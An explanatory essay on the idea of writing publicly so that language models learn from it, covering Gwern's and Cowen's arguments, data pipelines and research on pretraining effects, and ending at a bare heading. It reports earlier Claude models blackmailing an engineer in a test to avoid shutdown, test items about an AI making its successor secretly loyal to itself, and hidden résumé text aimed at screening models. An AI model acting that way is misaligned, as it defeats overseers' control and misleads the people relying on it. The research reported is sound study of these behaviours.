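# Writing for the AIs: Gwern and Tyler Cowen on public writing as future training data

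## What Gwern and Cowen proposed, and how public text reaches a model

"Writing for the AIs" means publishing text partly so that language models will learn from it. Language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text, largely from public writing. Anyone who writes in public may therefore have a small influence on the facts and preferences that appear in a model's answers, and on how well the model can imitate that writer. In 2024, the essayist Gwern Branwen and the economist Tyler Cowen began urging people to write with this influence in mind.

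Gwern is the pseudonym of a writer who runs Gwern.net, a site of long essays on AI and many other subjects. He says he learned to write by editing Wikipedia. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Gwern*, Dwarkesh Patel introduces him as one of the first people to see "LLM scaling" coming, meaning that models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power and data. According to his website, Tyler Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University, chairs the university's Mercatus Center and writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok. Both men had published a very large amount of free text online before they recommended writing for AIs.

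### What they said, and when

Gwern made the case first, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, which his index *Blog Posts* lists under 21 August 2024. He begins with the reasons to stay silent. Online text exposes its author to "truesight", a model's ability to infer from a passage alone who wrote it or facts about the writer. Some people also object on moral grounds to models training on their work. He still thinks silence is worse than writing. He argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop writing erase their "facts, values, preferences, goals, identity" from the future, by which he means from LLMs. He would pay to have Gwern.net in training corpora, the bodies of text from which models learn. He already uploads heavily documented code to GitHub so that models will suit his uses better.

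Gwern sees this as urgent because he guesses that developers will rely more and more on synthetic data, which is training text written by models. Human text from the early years would then shape that synthetic data and, through it, later models. He asks "Who knows how important it will be" and offers no estimate. He suggests that writers ask whether an LLM would benefit from learning a given text, and whether they would still write it if they knew an LLM could write it four years from now.

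The early replies to Gwern's comment were mostly practical. One reader pointed out that every search-engine spammer would say yes to the first of those questions. Another guessed that Reddit and GitHub were good places to write, if a text could pass developers' filters for votes, stars and language.

Cowen reposted most of the comment on Marginal Revolution that same month, under the title *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* He endorsed it without giving an argument, adding little beyond the remark that few people have the "purpose of mind" to believe such a thing.

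Patel also interviewed Gwern in August 2024 and published the interview that November. Branwen's *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* explains that Gwern did not want his voice or face in public, so Patel re-enacted the conversation with a friend and put an avatar in the friend's place. Patel asked whether the point of writing was to steer the "shoggoth" or to make one's own values and persona persist inside it. (A shoggoth is a formless monster from H. P. Lovecraft, and the word has become a nickname for the alien system behind a chatbot's friendly manner. A persona is a character or author that a model can speak as.) Gwern said it was both, comparing writing to voting and speaking of a sort of immortality. He was planning for human-level AI to arrive in about 2028, so he was already trying to write down preferences and judgments, which no AI could supply for him, and to skip projects that a later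 system could do just as well.

Cowen spoke to Patel on stage at the Progress Conference 2024, and the recording came out on 9 January 2025. While preparing, Patel had asked Claude to take on Cowen's persona, and found that this worked better than it had with other people's personas. Cowen thought this was because he had written so much on the internet, and added, "this is my immortality, right?" He said he had written his last book, *GOAT*, about the greatest economist of all time, mostly for the AIs, because he wanted them to know that he appreciated them. He said he was writing his next book even more for them, and that it would be free. It no longer mattered to him whether the *Times Literary Supplement* reviewed it, because he expected the AIs to find it and the book to shape how they saw him. He called anyone not writing for them "an idiot". He said they were already a big part of the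 audience and would eventually have money to spend, probably in cryptocurrency at first.

He did mention limits. He thought models were not yet very funny, and he said that when he judges grant applicants, a transcript of the call would give him perhaps a quarter of what he gets from seeing the person.

Cowen also told Patel that, as far as he could tell, no one else was doing this, although he had reposted Gwern's comment that August. In *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* (The American Scholar, 29 October 2025), the critic Dan Kagan-Kans traces all serious discussion of the idea to Gwern and says Cowen was channelling him. Gwern did publish the argument first. But *GOAT* appeared in 2023, so if Cowen's account of his motives is right, he was writing for models before Gwern advised anyone to.

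Cowen also expects less of AI than Gwern does. He told Patel that it would add something like half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and he insisted that even modest expectations were reason enough to write for AI. Gwern thinks such writing is urgent because he expects much more dramatic change. Kagan-Kans also notes that Cowen mainly wants to reach other people through the models, while Gwern is thinking about what the models themselves will become.

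Cowen's fullest written statement is his Bloomberg column of 17 January 2025, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*. He opens by telling everyone who has ever posted on social media that AIs are already part of their audience. His first reason to write for them is to teach them things. The long excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Should you be writing for the AIs?* includes two more reasons. One is to convince the models that the writer matters, so that they pass on the writer's ideas (Cowen calls this conjecture), and the other is intellectual immortality. Cowen extends the advice to people who never publish, because AIs now take notes at business meetings.

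In David Perell's interview *Tyler Cowen* (5 March 2025), Cowen said he now explains a little less background because the models already have it, and accepts that he may lose some human readers. He was also planning about twenty blog posts on undocumented periods of his life, such as ages four to seven, when he lived in Fall River, Massachusetts. A year later, Marginal Revolution (2026) announced a free online work of about 40,000 words on the history of economics. Cowen wrote all of it himself and attached it to Claude so that readers can discuss it with the model as they read.

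### From web page to model

Before a model can be trained on a new blog essay, a crawler has to find it. A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads pages. Commercial developers disclose little about their data, but according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), most use a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model whose developers started from 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents.

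Software then strips out menus, advertisements and footers to leave the main text. The version of a page that it processes can matter. Models keep flagging Gwern's private shorthand for Wikipedia links as a mistake, so he suspects that they train on the HTML pages of his site and not the plain-text versions.

The next step is removing duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026), which draws on twelve years of Common Crawl, went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion after exact copies were removed. A blacklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion. Posting the same essay in five places improves the odds that one copy gets through, but it probably won't make the essay count five times.

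Many developers also score the documents that remain. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the developers adapted existing language models to grade every document on qualities including factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammar and depth. Their crawl data ran to October 2025 and their report appeared in April 2026, which suggests that half a year or more may pass before any model trains on a new essay.

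If the essay survives, it goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the text one token at a time, and a token is on average about three quarters of an English word. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The essay's lasting effect is mostly a tiny change in those weights, though a model can memorise passages that appear often in the training data.

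The change is tiny because the corpus is enormous. *Olmo 3* used a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, and its smaller model went through that mix about once. A 2,000-word essay is roughly 2,700 tokens, or one part in two billion. A writer with ten million words online would supply about one part in 440,000. These shares measure how much of the training text a writer provides, and the effect on a narrow subject that few others write about could be much larger. Some texts are also used again after pretraining. *Olmo 3* added a stage of another 100 billion tokens, which combined its best pretraining data with material on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

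The developer then post-trains the model to shape how it behaves and what it will say, typically with example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for success at tasks. Post-training builds on what the model learned earlier, so a model may well have learned an essay's argument and still not repeat it as its own view.

Public text can also reach a model through retrieval, when a chatbot looks up web pages or documents while it answers. The text becomes part of the model's input for that conversation but doesn't change its weights. Andrew Ng's letter *AI Is Part of Your Online Audience* gives the example of a startup that has just published a software library. No model has trained on the documentation yet, so a model without web search can't recommend the library or write code with it. A model with web search may be able to do both the same day, and the documentation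 may enter training data later.

It can be hard to tell whether a model learned a writer's work in training or looked it up. Cowen happily reported that a reader had asked Perplexity about his views. Perplexity is a search engine that composes answers from pages it finds, so a good answer there shows that his writing is easy to look up but is very little evidence of what any model learned in training. Gwern distinguishes the two routes and wants his guide to the Gwern.net house style to work through both, as pretraining text and as something a model reads in a prompt or finds online.

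### Where a text drops out

A log-in requirement is the simplest way for a text to be kept from a model, and Cowen's own column has one. On Bloomberg Law's site, the column breaks off in the second paragraph, just as he begins to explain why one might want to teach AIs, so a crawler without an account gets only the opening. Such a crawler can fetch his case for immortality only because he pasted it into his blog.

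Many sites are missing from Common Crawl's archive. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of these, 7,787 answered a request, but only 2,254 of the 10,000 were on Common Crawl's list of domains recorded between July and September 2026. Some of the missing ones will be empty or parked pages, but the author of a new blog that nobody links to still can't assume that Common Crawl will visit it.

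Site owners can also turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a small file that lists what each crawler may fetch. If a company runs separate crawlers for training and retrieval, a site owner can allow one and disallow the other. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) distinguishes OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects training data, from OAI-SearchBot, which feeds its search engine, and ChatGPT-User, which opens a page at a user's request. But many crawlers do several jobs. *terms.txt* (2026) attributes more than a third of classified crawler requests to such mixed-use bots and warns that a rule against training can also make a site harder to find.

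Few ordinary websites refuse AI training outright, at least so far. Across 3.4 million sites in five European countries, Lawenda found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Often the owner didn't make that choice. Default settings of platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, so a blogger who wants to write for the AIs could be blocking them without knowing it.

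Large and careful publishers refuse far more often. Lawenda cites Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2026), who found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. That supports part of Gwern's complaint about people "going dark". Blocking late may also achieve little. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset of images and captions from Common Crawl and found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's bot. The researchers suspect that those owners added the rule after Common Crawl had already copied their sites.

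Quality filters are harder for a writer to see. According to the review of human-centred language models, filters that use Wikipedia and similar text as the standard for good writing tend to favour prose from wealthy, educated, urban places, and they often exclude whole communities and topics. Gwern and Cowen write the sort of prose these filters keep. Other people's writing may be less likely to get through, though this could change. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that unfiltered web text worked better than every filtered version once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. But the experiment used a pool of only about 670 million tokens, and developers who train on trillions still filter.

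### Three aims

Scott Alexander replied to Kagan-Kans's essay in late 2025 with *Writing For The AIs*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the idea left him "mostly muddled and occasionally creeped out." The post divides writing for AIs into three aims: helping AIs learn what the writer knows, presenting arguments in the hope that AIs come to believe them, and helping AIs model the writer in enough detail to recreate or simulate them later. Gwern's original list fits this division fairly well. Facts fall under the first aim; values, preferences and goals under the second; and identity under the third.

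Some of the aims require training, while others need only retrieval. Retrieval can bring a new fact to a reader within a day, and it can give a model a writer's collected works to imitate. Changing what a model favours when nobody has asked it to look anything up requires training, so the essay has to be crawled, pass the filters, and still influence the model after post-training.

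## Teaching models what one knows

Cowen argues for teaching models because people now take their questions to them. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025), HeraldNet's free reprint of his Bloomberg column, he says he uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects many more people to move in the same direction. If they do, a writer who persuades the models "even a smidgen" gains influence, because a slightly different answer reaches everyone who asks.

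Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to one of his own old blog posts. If it sends the next thousand curious people there too, he will consider the old post good work. The referral could come from a web search or from training, but the writer gains readers either way.

Cowen also conjectures that models may be more likely to pass on the ideas of writers who treat them as important, because scholars tend to cite people who cite them and models learn about reciprocity from human writing. He admits that nobody knows whether models do this. His example is that future AIs might rank Isaac Asimov above Ray Bradbury because Asimov was obsessed with robots. Such a ranking would be weak evidence of favouritism, since human critics already associate Asimov with robots and a model could have picked up their view. To return a favour, a model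 would have to connect a kind remark in one text with a choice about whom to cite in another, and Cowen gives no evidence that models make this connection.

Gwern's practical version of teaching models doesn't need an audience. He uploads code with documentation, his reasons and worked examples, and says that for the "trifling cost of some writing" the world's AI companies compete to make their models more useful to him. He can also check whether models have learned what he wrote. They haven't yet learned his shorthand for Wikipedia links, which he thinks appeared in a handful of GitHub files at most in their training data.

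### How often a fact has to appear

One mention is usually too little for a model to learn a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For trivia questions such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

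People who could see background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had had few, because the original model had already done badly on them. A writer who was one of a handful of sources on a subject had probably taught that model very little about it.

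Newer models do better. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. Ten times as many works on a topic would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.61, while a model ten times as large would raise it to about 0.81. Adding ten papers to a topic with only 32 would raise the score from 0.50 to about 0.51. These are correlations, and the count of scholarly works stands in for training data that the researchers couldn't see, so the formula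 gives only a rough idea of what one writer could do.

Across all 24 topics, the scores of the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had almost no correlation with the size of the literature. It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32, but the gap between large and small literatures was generally narrower than that. The best models may now be able to learn a subject from far fewer documents than BLOOM needed.

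Experiments with invented facts give cleaner evidence, because researchers control how often each fact appears in the training text. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added paraphrases of 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each repetition added less than the one before.

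Very little of this knowledge transferred between languages. In a small English–Arabic model, training on a fact in the other language was only 0.9% as effective as training on it in the language of the question. The figure was 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Commercial models are much larger and may transfer more, but a writer who wants to inform people who ask in Arabic would be wise to publish an Arabic translation.

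Varied wording helps too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports further training of two finished models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the models learned from repeated statements of a fact, their answers were often only roughly right, and they scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. Varied examples gave better results on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others. Variety may not help with very obscure subjects, though. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that models in continued pretraining learned little or nothing new about rarely mentioned people and places.

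A fact also competes with everything else in the corpus for space in the model. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. When biographies made up a fifth of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. At higher shares, it suddenly began to learn them. The paper compares this to packing a knapsack, since a small model has limited room and fills it with whatever most improves its predictions.

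Larger models have lower thresholds, and commercial models are thousands of times larger than that one, so the 3,000 figure doesn't apply to them. The remedies may still work, though. Models memorised many more biographies when the researchers used only a random subset, or added more compact versions, so that each remaining fact came up more often. This suggests that it helps for a writer to state a few important facts briefly and in several places.

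### A share of the corpus and a share of a subject

Suppose a prolific writer has published 5 million words, or about 6.7 million tokens. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, has more than 15 trillion tokens of English. The writer's share of that would be about one part in 2.25 million. But if the same person wrote 100 of the 1,000 documents on some rare subject, their share of the training data on that subject would be a tenth.

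Neither share measures influence directly. BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly ten points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. On that pattern, going from 900 to 1,000 documents would add only about half a point, even though the new documents are a tenth of the total. The result is very different if those 100 documents contain a fact that nobody else has recorded, because the number of documents containing that fact goes from zero to 100.

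This suggests that writers teach models most by publishing what only they know, and very little by restating what hundreds of others have written. That favours Gwern's version of the argument, because he is often the only possible source on why his code works as it does. Cowen also hopes to change a model's take on a topic, which will usually be harder if many other people write about it.

### Advice on form, and what it costs

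Cowen's simplest advice is to make the text free to read. He did this with his 2026 book *The Marginal Revolution*, about the economic idea that people make decisions by weighing a little more of one thing against a little less of another. The book's page calls it a "generative book". Readers can ask the attached AI to summarise it, make an index or argue with a claim, or they can upload the text to a model of their choice. They can do all this before any model has trained on the book. Giving a book away means giving up sales, which is easier for a professor than for someone who lives by writing.

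It also gives every reader a critic to consult. In New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), a sceptical reader asked the book's AI how language models could count as a way of understanding language when nobody understands the models. The AI answered that they were more like a telescope than like Newtonian mechanics. When the reader pointed out that this was a much weaker claim, the AI agreed that Cowen "may be overstating his case". One conversation proves little, but this one counts slightly against Cowen's reciprocity conjecture, because the model had a very friendly author's book to hand and still conceded the point to the reader.

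Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, predicts in The Technium's *Paying AIs to Read My Books* that authors will soon pay AI companies to train on their books, because a work that models don't know will be "essentially unknown". He was writing after Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies. Kelly found four of his own books in the pirate library and felt honoured.

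Kelly also writes that models will read a book more carefully than any human reader, footnotes included, and that they need to read it only once. That fairly describes a model with the book in its prompt, but it doesn't fit training very well, because a fact usually has to appear many times in the training data for a model to learn it.

Kelly advises writers to use clear structure, explicit arguments and well-defined concepts. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN.net, disliked the whole essay and said he planned to keep writing for humans. One person replied that good authors already try to be clear, precise and persuasive. Another reported that marketing copy at work had failed both as plain English and as material for AI search. If they are right, writers can follow much of Kelly's advice without making their work worse for human readers.

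Writing for both people and models takes extra work when they need different things. Andrew Ng writes in *AI Is Part of Your Online Audience* that models are worse than people at navigating complicated websites but much better at taking in long, dense text. For a software library, he suggests one long file that describes every function and gives an example or two of each. People would find this file painful to read, so the developer may have to write a second version of the documentation for them.

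Gwern has written a *Manual of Style* for his site that is "intended primarily for third-parties like LLMs". It calls for an abstract at the top of each page, definitions of unfamiliar terms where they first appear, and code comments that explain why the author chose one approach over another. Gwern wants the finished version to explain his conventions as if a model had never read his work. He thought the draft was probably useful as training text but had no idea whether it would help a current model that read it in a prompt. He also tries to avoid hedging, even at the risk of making claims too strong, which could do harm because a model that learns from such prose may learn his claims without learning how uncertain they are.

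Cowen, by contrast, habitually leaves out background. This is probably safe for common knowledge, which appears many times elsewhere in training data, but riskier for anything only the author knows. Kandpal and colleagues counted a document as relevant to a question only if it named both the subject and the answer, and an essay that only implies one of them may not teach a model either.

### How long the value lasts

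Alexander agrees that teaching models is useful, but he thinks this is temporary. Models now need him to review the evidence on a question and write a good summary. He expects that in a few years they will "cut out the middleman" and do this equally well themselves.

Cowen thought that time had already come for some subjects by early 2025. He told Perell that an AI research tool had written him a ten-page article on David Ricardo's theory of rent that was better than Wikipedia and everything else he could find through Google. He thought models already answered most economics questions better than he did, and he called many books he might have written obsolete. He chose mentoring for his next book because he has been both a mentor and a mentee and thought readers would want to hear about it from a person.

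Some of Alexander's readers made a similar distinction. They replied that the best explainers rely on experience nobody has written down, and that an essay also argues for which evidence matters. The point about experience is stronger, because a model may learn to judge evidence as well as any essayist but can't review an observation that nobody has published.

So Alexander is probably right about reviews of published evidence, which are a large part of what he writes. Gwern's test, whether a model could write the same thing four years later, would also rule out many of them. Interviews, measurements, local history and the reasons behind a piece of code would pass it. Better models could make such writing more valuable, if they need fewer documents to learn from it.

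### Spam and state media

Gwern's other test, whether a text is useful for a model to learn, is much easier to pass, because the writer judges his own text. This was the point of the LessWrong reply about search-engine spammers. Ng expects spammers to start targeting models, and he mentions job applicants who hide tiny, faint text in a résumé to tell a screening model that they are very well qualified.

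Governments can do this on a much larger scale, even when they aren't thinking about AI. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages matching 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

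Commercial models had almost certainly trained on some of this material. The researchers gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, and so did random Chinese web pages. A determined group could write that many articles, but they might have much less effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens. In this experiment they were the only text in an extra round of training, and Llama 2 had previously been trained on relatively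 little Chinese.

The rest of the evidence is less direct. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within the country, models answering in that language gave more favourable answers about governments with tighter control of the media. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone, but that state influence on training data best explains the results of all of them.

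Independent publishers may be making the problem worse by withdrawing. Li and colleagues studied English web pages from state media, which they define to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under government editorial control produced 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the last sharp rise to independent outlets blocking crawlers while most controlled ones stayed open. This fits Gwern's warning about people who withdraw, although state media of every kind made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025. The share is far higher in some smaller languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

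State media can also influence a model through retrieval. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the answers moved toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English-language outlets, which write for foreigners.

Developers can filter some of this out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers screened Russian-language data for state propaganda. They cite official lists of banned sites and also filter by topic, because Russian law suppresses one side of some debates. In the Chinese case, lists of sites alone wouldn't be enough, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news site. The rest had been copied or quoted elsewhere on the web.

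## Moving models toward one's values

Gwern wants models to learn what he values as well as what he knows. His LessWrong comment and his interview with Patel together give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models learn what people value by predicting text, as they learn everything else.
2. A value that nobody has put into text doesn't exist for a model.
3. Early models will write much of the training data for later ones, so text that gets in early may have effects that grow.
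4. People outside the AI laboratories have almost no other way to influence what AI becomes.
5. So they should write now.

Gwern Branwen told Patel that unless someone works at a leading lab or holds one of a few key roles, their influence "rounds off to 0". The third premise comes from the comment, in which Gwern imagines models learning from synthetic data and from worlds and civilisations they create themselves.

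The second premise matters less than it seems to, because people have already written down most values millions of times. The fourth makes writing the best option most people have, but writing could still achieve almost nothing. The third is the most important and the least certain, since later generations of models could also lose what the first ones learned.

Gwern compares writing to voting, because text is one of the few ways to influence a language model. But an election gives each person one vote and counts all votes equally under a published rule. With a model, the developer decides which text to train on and how often, and can change the model's behavior afterwards in post-training. A spammer can also cast the equivalent of millions of votes. People who defend voting as a way to influence results usually multiply the small chance of deciding the election by the large stakes. Gwern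 describes the large stakes but doesn't estimate the chance that one person's writing will affect a model.

### Averaging or reasoning

Scott Alexander doubts that an essay can change a model's view on a disputed question. On Astral Codex Ten, he imagines writing a good argument for atheism and asks whether it would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. He expects post-training to determine their religious views instead. He thinks companies will train models to be neutral on religion because the subject is too sensitive to leave to the pretraining data. Even if they didn't, he expects that training models for other traits would shift their religious opinions, as he thinks training for helpfulness shifts them toward Buddhism.

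He then supposes that post-training doesn't settle it, either because companies change their methods or because AIs overcome their training. A model might take a weighted average of all the religious opinions in its corpus. One essay would have almost no effect against thousands of years of writing about God, and only someone who published thousands of books could hope to shift the average. Or the model might reason through the question itself. A superintelligence could do this far better than Alexander, so his essay would add nothing.

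The proposal therefore works only if a model falls within a narrow range. It must judge arguments well enough to give one good essay more weight than millions of careless Reddit comments, but it must not have already learned the argument from thousands of journal articles or be able to work it out unaided. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would give this result.

One Astral Codex Ten reader answered that any superintelligence has to start out less capable than people and learn from something, which could include a good essay. This makes the middle case more plausible, though it might not last long, and the essay's influence would have to survive everything the model learned afterward. Other readers doubted that models have beliefs to change, since a model will argue either side on request. One reply was that an AI working as a researcher still has to decide whether to stop for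 the Sabbath, and that this is enough to make the question matter.

Alexander's dilemma is also a stronger objection to writing down arguments than to writing down preferences. A superintelligence might work out whether God exists, but to use Gwern's own example, it would need some record of his tastes to work out which ice cream he likes. Even with that record, a model wouldn't necessarily act on his preferences, so training would still have to give it that goal.

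In The American Scholar, Dan Kagan-Kans asks whether a writer's influence on AI would grow or shrink over successive models. Each training run might amplify a persuasive idea until a later AI holds it strongly. Or smarter AIs might rely less and less on human ideas, in which case people would have a "rather uninspiring amount of influence," as the alignment researcher Adam Scholl told him. Kagan-Kans doubts he could strongly influence a being far more intelligent than himself, except perhaps on simple moral questions that don't depend much on intelligence.

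He defends writing anyway. People vote without expecting to change the result because they think it matters morally to make their wishes known, and he would treat writing for AI the same way while nobody knows how things will turn out. This defence doesn't depend on influence compounding, and it gives writers less reason than Gwern's argument does to hurry or to change what they write.

### Experiments on pretraining text

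In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Others received extra synthetic documents, usually about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and behaved well or badly.

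The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often models chose the bad action, before and after identical post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
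| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra text about bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra text about bad AIs, at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Extra text about good AIs, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Extra text about good AIs, at the very end | 1% | 15% |

Text about good AIs had a large effect, and most of it remained after post-training. The effect also carried over to questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. On those questions, the rate before post-training fell from 40% to 6%.

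The effect of ordinary web text is more relevant to Gwern's purposes, because the public wrote it. Removing discussion of AI from the pretraining data lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. After post-training, the gap was 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the instructions at the start of the conversation. So what people write about AI seems to influence how models behave. But this was the combined effect of everyone who had written about AI, and the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data.

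Extra text about bad AIs throughout training left the finished model better behaved than ordinary text did, but the same kind of text at the very end left it worse behaved. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct in post-training. A writer who wants to influence a model can't choose when in training it will see an essay, and so might not know whether the essay will improve or worsen its behaviour.

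The effect was also fairly narrow, as the extra documents made little difference to general personality traits such as agreeableness. And 1% of a corpus is a lot of text. The synthetic documents in the main runs came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly what 800 writers would produce if each published five million words. It would take more than 20,000 such writers to produce 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

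These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that large companies now use, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same hypothesis in March 2026. (Midtraining is a late stage of training on documents, just before post-training.) *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found the effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason, and saw no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

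Baines and colleagues also ran their own experiments, on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They trained the largest on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading voyages to ships' crews, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. Because these decisions fit either motive, the earlier text determined which one the model followed when the two later conflicted. The model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, while a copy trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time.

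The researchers then changed 164 of the sample decisions (2%) to favour the cheaper crew over the charter. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

This supports a qualified version of Alexander's first objection. A few post-training examples can override a vast amount of earlier text, but earlier text can matter a great deal on questions that post-training doesn't settle. That may be why the effects in Tice and colleagues' experiment lasted. Their questions were about deception and seeking power, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse and toxic language. Companies do pay attention to religion, so an essay on atheism is unlikely to move models. A writer might do better with a value that no company trains or tests for.

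### What developers can do

Anthropic, which makes Claude, deliberately uses training text to instil values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably largely from science fiction.

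They then trained models on synthetic documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about admirable AIs. In the best case this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in separate runs the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Example conversations worked with far less text. Training on 3 million tokens of Claude advising people on ethical dilemmas cut the average rate across three similar tests from 22% to about 1%.

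The two kinds of training can reinforce each other. In related experiments, Anthropic first trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended values, then fine-tuned it on example behaviour. The combination worked better than fine-tuning alone with anywhere from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

The values themselves come from *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), who say it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. They thank external reviewers for their contributions, so at least a few outsiders have had a more direct influence than a blogger can hope for. They also list several Claude models as authors, so earlier models are already helping to write what later ones learn from, as Gwern predicted. But Anthropic decides what to ask those models for and what to keep, so a blogger could influence this material only through what the models had already learned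 from the blog.

Some evidence suggests that values last better when they are introduced early in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) added short first-person moral reflections to about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. A 3-billion-parameter model that saw these from the start chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas less often than one that saw the same reflections only at the end. The gap was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a smaller model and corpus. The benefits shrank when post-training didn't match the reflections.

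"Early" here means early in one model's training, whereas Gwern means early in the history of AI. An essay from 2024 could appear at any point in a 2027 training run.

People with a cause can use the same methods if they have a model to train. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes one such attempt. It cites earlier research which found that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour but has much less effect on behaviour learned in pretraining. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that this robustness has limits.

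In all these experiments, researchers chose the text and put it directly into training, often in large amounts and shortly before post-training. Someone who publishes an essay controls only what it says. None of the experiments followed one person's writing through several generations of models, which a test of Gwern's compounding premise would require.

### Five thousand novels

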